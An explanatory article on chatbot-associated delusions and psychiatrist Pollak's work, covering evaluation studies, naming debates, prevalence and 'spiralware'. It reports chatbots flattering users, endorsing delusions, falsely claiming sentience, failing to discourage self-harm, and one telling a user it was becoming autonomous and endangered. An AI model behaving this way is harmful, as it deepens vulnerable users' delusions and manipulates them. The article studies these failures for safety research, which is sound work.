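GPT-5.2 and Claude used the earlier conversation as evidence that Lee was unwell. When he asked for a letter telling his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 refused and instead drafted one saying that he was frightened and needed support. Claude typically broke off, admitted that its earlier replies had contributed to the problem and directed him to other people. It still made mistakes when given the full transcript, and in one reply it affirmed Lee's "awakening" while trying to stop him from recruiting followers.

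The raters scored praise separately from acceptance of the delusion. They found little praise from any of the chatbots, and none in several of the most damaging replies. If this holds more widely, removing compliments from a chatbot's replies could leave most of the danger in place.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), a later study of chatbots over many turns, criticises the experiment for testing only five models, using an adaptive script and leaving out delusions about AI. Five models is a small sample, but the script adapted only while the researcher was creating the transcript, and every chatbot then received identical text. Anima's claims to be conscious also make AI part of the delusion, although Lee's central belief is about the simulation.

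A more basic limit is that Lee was a role-played user. The researchers scored single replies that he never answered, so they could not see whether he would have accepted Claude's change of course, felt betrayed by it or gone to a more agreeable chatbot. They also could not measure whether his conviction weakened or whether he called anyone. Claude's replies were also the warmest, which might make a real user more willing to listen or more attached to the chatbot, but this test cannot show which.

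### Newer models and real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models using the words of real users. From the logs of 18 people in Moore's earlier study, they selected 589 stretches of conversation, averaging about 19 messages, in which the original chatbot had behaved badly or a user had expressed thoughts of self-harm or violence. They gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, had GPT-5.1 score its reply, discarded the reply and moved on to the next message. The table shows how often some of the models produced three of the 16 behaviours, as a percentage of the replies scored for each.

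| Chatbot | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies in the logs | 85.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 37.4 |

Moore and colleagues advise against comparing companies, because the models came out at different times, but the ranking is much the same as in the earlier experiment. GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, though it still failed to discourage self-harm in 30 per cent of replies. Newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 discouraged self-harm slightly less often than the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5, which did so in 52.3 per cent of replies.

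That failure rate rose to 41.1 per cent when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. This seems to contradict Nicholls and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.2 became safer with more context. The studies used different models and users, but they may also describe different stages of a conversation. Most of GPT-5.2's improvement came between no context and 50 turns, by which point the conversation contained enough to show that Lee was ill. DelusionEval starts with some context and adds far more. A chatbot might therefore need some history to recognise the problem, then become less reliable as the conversation goes on. Claude's small decline between 50 and 116 turns fits this, though nobody has tested one model across the whole range.

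GPT-4o endorsed delusions far less often in DelusionEval than the chatbots had in the original conversations, even though it or a closely related model had written most of the original replies. This is partly because the researchers had picked out the worst parts of those conversations. But the users' version of ChatGPT may also have had standing instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the test left out. If so, DelusionEval underestimates the risk.

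Both research groups tested the chatbots through an API, a connection for programmers, whereas the public uses an app or website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes in 56 conversations of 20 turns, with another AI model playing the user. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the ChatGPT site, while GPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the site. When the researchers tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave in the app, or how the same product will behave a few months later.

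### What Pollak asks of companies, clinicians and families

Companies could answer some of these questions from their own records, but Pollak told The Thinking Mind Podcast that they do not give researchers enough access. He thinks the most useful study would link conversations that look delusional to what happened to the user afterwards, though he concedes that this would be ethically and technically difficult. Hundreds of researchers now also hold fake delusional conversations to test chatbots, and these may look just like real ones in a company's logs.

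He also wants people with experience of any mental illness to have a say in how companies design chatbots. He argues that a small and demographically narrow group currently makes those decisions, while psychiatrists concentrate on specialised therapy apps that most people seeking help from AI do not use. His team is building an interactive demonstration to show users that a chatbot is not a neutral tool. In it, the same conversation takes different courses depending on how sycophantic, warm or enthusiastic the chatbot is.

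Nicholls and colleagues add that companies should share what they learn about safety. As long as some chatbots will confirm a delusion, users who want confirmation can switch to one of them.

The simplest recommendation for clinicians is to ask every patient about AI use. If the Danish student's doctors had asked, they might have learned about his use of ChatGPT while he was still in hospital.

Pollak advises families to ask with curiosity how a relative uses the chatbot, which can reveal whether they have begun to trust it above everyone else. Telling them that they are talking rubbish to a robot is unlikely to help, he says. He warns against just taking the laptop away, which can make people extremely angry, and prefers to encourage less use, time outdoors and time with people who have other points of view.

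Pollak thinks doctors should try behavioural and cognitive approaches before routinely prescribing antipsychotics, because some people seem to improve once they stop using chatbots compulsively. He gave this opinion in an interview, based on a limited number of cases. It is not treatment guidance, and it doesn't address whether patients should stop medication they already take. He sees two difficulties with this approach: health services can seldom provide emergency talking therapy, and some of the people whose cases he has seen had only delusions at first but later developed hallucinations too.

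## Pollak's public commentary on the name "AI psychosis" and on wider changes in belief

Pollak objects to the name "AI psychosis" because most of the people it describes do not have the full syndrome of psychosis. He told The Thinking Mind Podcast that people in the early reports had complex delusions and little else. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), of which Pollak is the last author, likewise describes hallucinations and disordered thought as uncommon in the cases so far.

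Pollak acknowledges exceptions in people who went on to have hallucinations and, much more rarely, disordered thought. He says either these people were already at high risk of an illness like schizophrenia or the chatbot affected them unusually strongly, and he does not think anyone can yet tell which. Morrin and colleagues also know of people who neglected food and sleep for a grand project with a chatbot but held no clearly delusional belief. Pollak's preferred name, "AI-associated delusions", does not fit those cases either.

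A catch-all label can also stop a doctor from looking for the cause. Morrin and colleagues warn clinicians against calling every case "AI psychosis" and ask them to consider bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, drug use and dementia. The lesson of Pollak's work on autoimmune psychosis is similar.

### Why the name survives, and what might replace it

In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026), Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, objects that "AI psychosis" implies that the AI causes the illness, when heavy chatbot use might be a symptom of it. One of his patients takes a lot of showers during manic episodes, and nobody would say that the showers cause the mania. Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis", which avoids implying that AI is the cause but keeps the word "psychosis", which Pollak dislikes.

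People who keep "AI psychosis" mostly treat it as a provisional description that readers already know. Lee cites Hudon and Stip, two University of Montreal researchers who use it but stress that it is not a diagnosis. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) and the title of a paper Pollak wrote with Nicholls and Hutto both put the phrase in quotation marks. A familiar name is also useful, as Jim and the Danish student both worked out what had happened to them after reading news stories. But people can also become more confident in a familiar name as they use it. Psychiatric News wrote of "AI-induced psychosis" when it covered the Vanderbilt study, although the study did not establish causation.

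Several alternatives are in circulation:

- *Technological folie à deux*, from Dohnány and colleagues, draws attention to the exchange between user and chatbot but suggests two deluded minds.
- An *over-valued idea* is an established psychiatric term for a belief that someone holds deeply and out of proportion to the evidence, but which falls short of a delusion. A psychiatry resident proposed it in a comment on *Folie à machine*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. Morrin and colleagues discuss a related term, "extreme overvalued belief", but note that people usually share such beliefs with a subculture, whereas a chatbot may only be returning the user's own.
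- *Spiral* is the users' own word. In an essay on what he calls the ecology of belief, Pollak (2026) describes the term as brilliant and compares it to "Long Covid", which patients also named. Some people use it for experiences they do not regard as an illness, however, so it would make a poor clinical category.

The term "AI psychosis" fits the spiritual experiences worst. In *From chatbots to astral intelligences*, Treasure (2025) describes people with AI-related spiritual beliefs who show no signs of paranoia or delusion, and objects that the press often applies the term to them.

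### A world rather than a belief

Pollak is not fully satisfied with "delusion" either. He told The Thinking Mind Podcast that the word "slightly undersells it", because the person is living inside a whole narrative.

The Documentary Podcast's *Under the influence of AI* (2026), a BBC World Service programme featuring Pollak, tells the story of Adam, a man in Northern Ireland. A chatbot told him that it was becoming autonomous, had a cure for cancer and was in danger. Adam decided that he had to save it, whatever the consequences. Each of these beliefs supports the others, and together they give Adam a role in the story. Pollak thinks it is beside the point whether they count as four delusions or one.

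Pollak draws on an approach that treats delusions as attempts to make sense of an experience that feels intensely meaningful. He suggests that in chatbot cases, this experience may be the feeling of revelation that comes from suddenly seeming to have access to a great deal of truth. If he is right, disproving the cure for cancer might not help Adam much, since the feeling would remain and could attach to something else. This account is plausible, but it rests on what people say after an episode, when they have had time to turn it into a story.

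Pollak's larger complaint is that psychiatrists could argue endlessly about whether these are "really" delusions. He thinks the same mechanisms may cause delusions in one person, a spiritual experience in another and a political shift in a third, so a profession that studies only the delusions would miss most of what is happening. He told the podcast that psychiatry risked "consigning ourselves to irrelevance". When he raises AI with colleagues, they tend to talk about analysing large datasets, writing clinic letters or predicting who will respond to a drug. In the essay he calls some of their resistance to speculation reactionary, and finds it odd in a profession so cautious about risk.

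He is right that the mechanism matters more than the name, but labels also have practical consequences. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe an antipsychotic needs to know whether the patient has a psychotic illness, and anyone counting cases must first define what counts as one.

### How common are the cases?

Pollak says "pretty decisively" that emergency departments are not overflowing with people who have AI-associated delusions. He finds this puzzling, given the amount of press coverage. His team hopes to run a surveillance study with the Royal College of Psychiatrists, the UK's professional body for psychiatrists, and to search electronic health records.

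The best-known number is much larger. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations that looked worrying came to 560,000 people in October 2025, when there were 800 million users. No clinician examined these people. Some may have been writing fiction or testing the chatbot, and others may have simply mentioned a long-standing illness. The figure includes mania, and it doesn't measure whether the chatbot made anyone worse. Weekly figures also can't be added up over a year, because the same person may appear many times.

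OpenAI said the estimate was uncertain and might change significantly. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the company has not disclosed how it detects such conversations, and even members of its own wellbeing advisory council do not know how it arrived at the number.

The figure from the Vanderbilt records is far lower. The researchers judged that 28 patients' symptoms had worsened with chatbot use, which is 0.013 per cent of everyone who had received mental health care there. According to Lee, the researchers searched 578,058 records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, narrowed the results to patients with a psychosis diagnosis, and read the notes of the 73 who remained. As in the Danish search, the count is probably too low because doctors may not have asked about chatbots. It also leaves out people who never sought care.

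The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one describes a week of ChatGPT users and the other describes more than three years of psychiatric patients. But OpenAI's estimate is compatible with emergency departments seeing few such cases. If one in a hundred of the 560,000 went to hospital (an invented rate), that would be 5,600 people worldwide, too few for staff at most hospitals to notice. Morrin and colleagues call the cases "presumably infrequent", but describe this judgement as provisional. They suggest a reporting system like the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors and patients report suspected side effects of medicines. This would bring in more cases, but not the number of users needed to calculate a rate.

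### The dials of belief

If the same mechanism affects people with and without delusions, researchers should be able to describe it without mentioning illness. Morrin, Nicholls, Quinton Deeley and Pollak try to do this in *Playing with the dials of belief*, which appeared as a preprint and then in a journal in August 2026.

Morrin and colleagues treat what a chatbot writes as *testimony*, meaning information about the world from an apparently social source. They call the weight a person gives to a source *precision*. The "dials" are chatbot features that may change precision, including memory, warmth, adaptation to the user, response speed and variety of wording. In the preprint, *Playing with the dials of belief*, the four wrote that these settings "weight the precision" of testimony. The published abstract proposes only that they can alter it.

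A weighted average shows how this could work. Suppose Ben half-wonders whether his neighbour's porch light is a signal to him. On a scale from 0 to 100, his conviction is 10, and his existing view has a weight of 4. A chatbot tells him that the pattern looks deliberate, which corresponds to a conviction of 90. (All the numbers are invented.)

- With a neutral chatbot that remembers nothing about him, Ben gives the claim a weight of 1. His new conviction is (4 × 10 + 1 × 90) ÷ 5, or 26.
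- With a warm chatbot that remembers his earlier worries, he gives the same claim a weight of 4. His new conviction is (4 × 10 + 4 × 90) ÷ 8, or 50.

The claim is the same in both cases. If the chatbot repeats it the next day and Ben treats the repetition as new evidence, his conviction rises to about 37 with the neutral chatbot and 63 with the warm one. He would be wrong to count the repetition as new evidence, because the second reply may only reflect what he and the chatbot had already said. Unlike a friend who had seen the porch light herself, the chatbot is not a separate source.

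Some experiments support parts of this account. Morrin and colleagues cite one by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's political views more extreme and more certain, and participants tended to see the chatbot as unbiased. In another study, longer answers made users more confident even when the extra text did not improve accuracy. Chatbots can also move people towards the evidence. In a randomised trial, conversations with one durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But these results all concern ordinary opinions. Nobody has shown that turning up the same settings produces a delusion, and Morrin and colleagues' paper contains no new data.

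In the Pulitzer Center article, Pollak lists sycophancy as one of the dials. The paper more precisely treats it as the combined result of training, persona, memory and other settings, so a company can't reduce it without affecting other things.

### Settings as drugs

Morrin and colleagues compare the dials to psychiatric drugs, which can also change how significant things seem and how easily people revise their beliefs. Warm, agreeable settings with a long memory might resemble a rise in dopamine, which can make chance events seem personally important. A chatbot that politely disagrees might act somewhat like an antipsychotic, which blocks dopamine. Moderately varied wording might loosen fixed ideas a little, as psychedelics are thought to.

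The analogy is about effects on belief. Morrin and colleagues call it a "constrained heuristic" and do not claim that a warm chatbot changes the brain in the way a dopamine drug does. The analogy is also limited because a tablet contains the same dose whatever the patient thinks of it, whereas a chatbot's replies change with what the user types.

The comparison is more useful when it involves real drugs. Morrin and colleagues predict that a warm, agreeable chatbot will change people's beliefs faster if they take dopamine-boosting medicines and more slowly if they take antipsychotics. Researchers could test this by varying one trait, such as warmth, in small steps and comparing the two groups. The prediction develops the hypothesis behind Pollak's few Parkinson's cases, but those cases can't independently test it because they helped inspire it. Pollak seems to have mixed feelings about brain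 chemistry here. He told the podcast, speaking as a biological psychiatrist, that ideas from psychotherapy, such as projection, would be more immediately useful than neurotransmitters.

### GPT-4o as a natural experiment

Pollak told The Observer, in the article republished by the Pulitzer Center, that chatbot models are "natural experiments on human psychology". In a natural experiment, researchers study a change they did not make, ideally by comparing people it affected with similar people it did not. According to the article, Pollak and other experts see GPT-4o's most sycophantic period as the clearest evidence yet that companies can shape what users believe. The article also reports that after OpenAI changed the model, fewer users seemed to grow attached and the most extreme effects appeared to ease.

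However, the episode is badly flawed as an experiment. The article describes a period of two weeks, but by OpenAI's dates users had the faulty update for five days at most. It reached users so quickly that there was no obvious comparison group. Press coverage was growing at the same time, and nobody outside the company measured users' beliefs before and after the update. The episode shows that a company can unintentionally make a chatbot sycophantic for a vast number of people within days, but not how many people changed their beliefs as a result, or whether anyone became deluded who would otherwise have stayed well.

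OpenAI had tried the new version on some users before releasing it, so it may have the data for a better comparison than any outsider could make. Morrin and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, the company has released no data on how the changes affected users' conversations. They want companies to announce major changes of this kind and monitor the effects. Social media provides a precedent from 2012, when Facebook deliberately altered the emotional tone of 689,003 users' news feeds, and those users' own posts shifted in the same direction. Outsiders know about this change because Facebook published the result.

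### Bubbles of two

In his essay on the ecology of belief, Pollak asks what happens if millions of people each work out what is true with their own chatbot. He starts from an idea he credits to Morrin, that the online echo chambers of the 2010s are turning into something new. People in an echo chamber at least share standards with one another, whereas a user deep in a spiral shares them only with the chatbot, in what Pollak calls "a bubble of two".

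Pollak acknowledges that much of what follows is speculation, but says he would rather look silly than be caught unprepared. He considers some of his scenarios much more likely than others.

| Scenario | Pollak's own view | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Society loses any shared standard of truth | Unlikely, because people will adapt | Some users who trust a chatbot above everyone else |
| Companies sell chatbots designed to produce revelations | Very plausible | Apps that promise spiritual awakening |
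| Gurus and influencers sell chatbot copies of themselves | Inevitable | Several such copies |
| A shared household chatbot draws a whole family into a delusion | Possible | Shared voice assistants such as Alexa |

Pollak calls the products in the second row *spiralware*. In *Spiralware*, on his Substack, Error Signals, he defines the term as AI that someone has deliberately set up to bring about spiritual or existential change. One app, Oversoul, ranks its users from "Seeker" to "Awakened". Another, Spiritual Gurus AI, offers conversations with Krishna, Jesus and Buddha, advertises itself as cheaper than therapy and addresses people struggling with addiction. As a clinician, Pollak worries most about apps that speak as the user's own "higher self", because people can dismiss a guru's advice as someone else's opinion but may find it harder to dismiss advice that seems to come from themselves.

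The best-developed chatbot copy of a guru is The Architect, which the entrepreneur and mystic Robert Edward Grant announced to about 700,000 Instagram followers in early 2025. It began as a free version of ChatGPT and is now a premium feature of the streaming service Gaia. In May 2026, Grant led a paid pilgrimage to Stonehenge and other ancient sites, where participants gathered around a phone to consult it.

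Pollak fears that such copies will remove a practical limit on manipulation. A cult leader can work on only a limited number of followers at once, but a chatbot copy can talk to each of them alone at three in the morning, remember their doubts and urge them to cut off their families. There would be no visible group for outsiders to notice. He imagines an 11-year-old boy talking all night to a copy of the influencer Andrew Tate that has information about which girls the boy likes.

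These products exist, but it is still mostly conjecture that they cause harm. Pollak relied largely on product pages, anecdotes and press coverage, and used Claude and ChatGPT to find examples and check facts. He does not think all the apps are harmful, and he praises one, Ask The Goddess, for telling users that its answers are symbolic and not predictions. His team's SAIPIENT study, now at the analysis stage, investigates how people use AI for spirituality and what they experience.

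### Companionship and curiosity

Pollak grants that many people gain something from conversations with chatbots. Some are lonely or feel that nobody understands them, and a chatbot may give them a sense of belonging they have never had. He told The Thinking Mind Podcast that psychiatrists have to listen to these users. Others report life-changing spiritual experiences with no bad effects. In *Spiralware* he writes that much of this wider range of experience may be "benign or valuable".

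Of the benefits of chatbots, Pollak describes curiosity most warmly. For people whose jobs or families have left little room for it, following an idea for hours can be thrilling, and he sees something beautiful in a plumber who suddenly starts writing philosophy. He also thinks some spirals begin this way, because someone who has not felt that excitement for years may mistake the pleasure of learning for a discovery about the universe. He suspects that philosophers and mathematicians are less at risk because they know the feeling, at least within their own subjects. Researchers could test this by comparing the occupations of people who report spirals with those of chatbot users overall.

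These benefits make it harder to decide how a company should adjust its chatbot's behaviour. Pollak writes that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less sycophantic model, far more people lost a companion they valued than lost something that was destabilising them. He gives no figures for either group. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after protests, and some users held a funeral for the model when the company retired it in February 2026.
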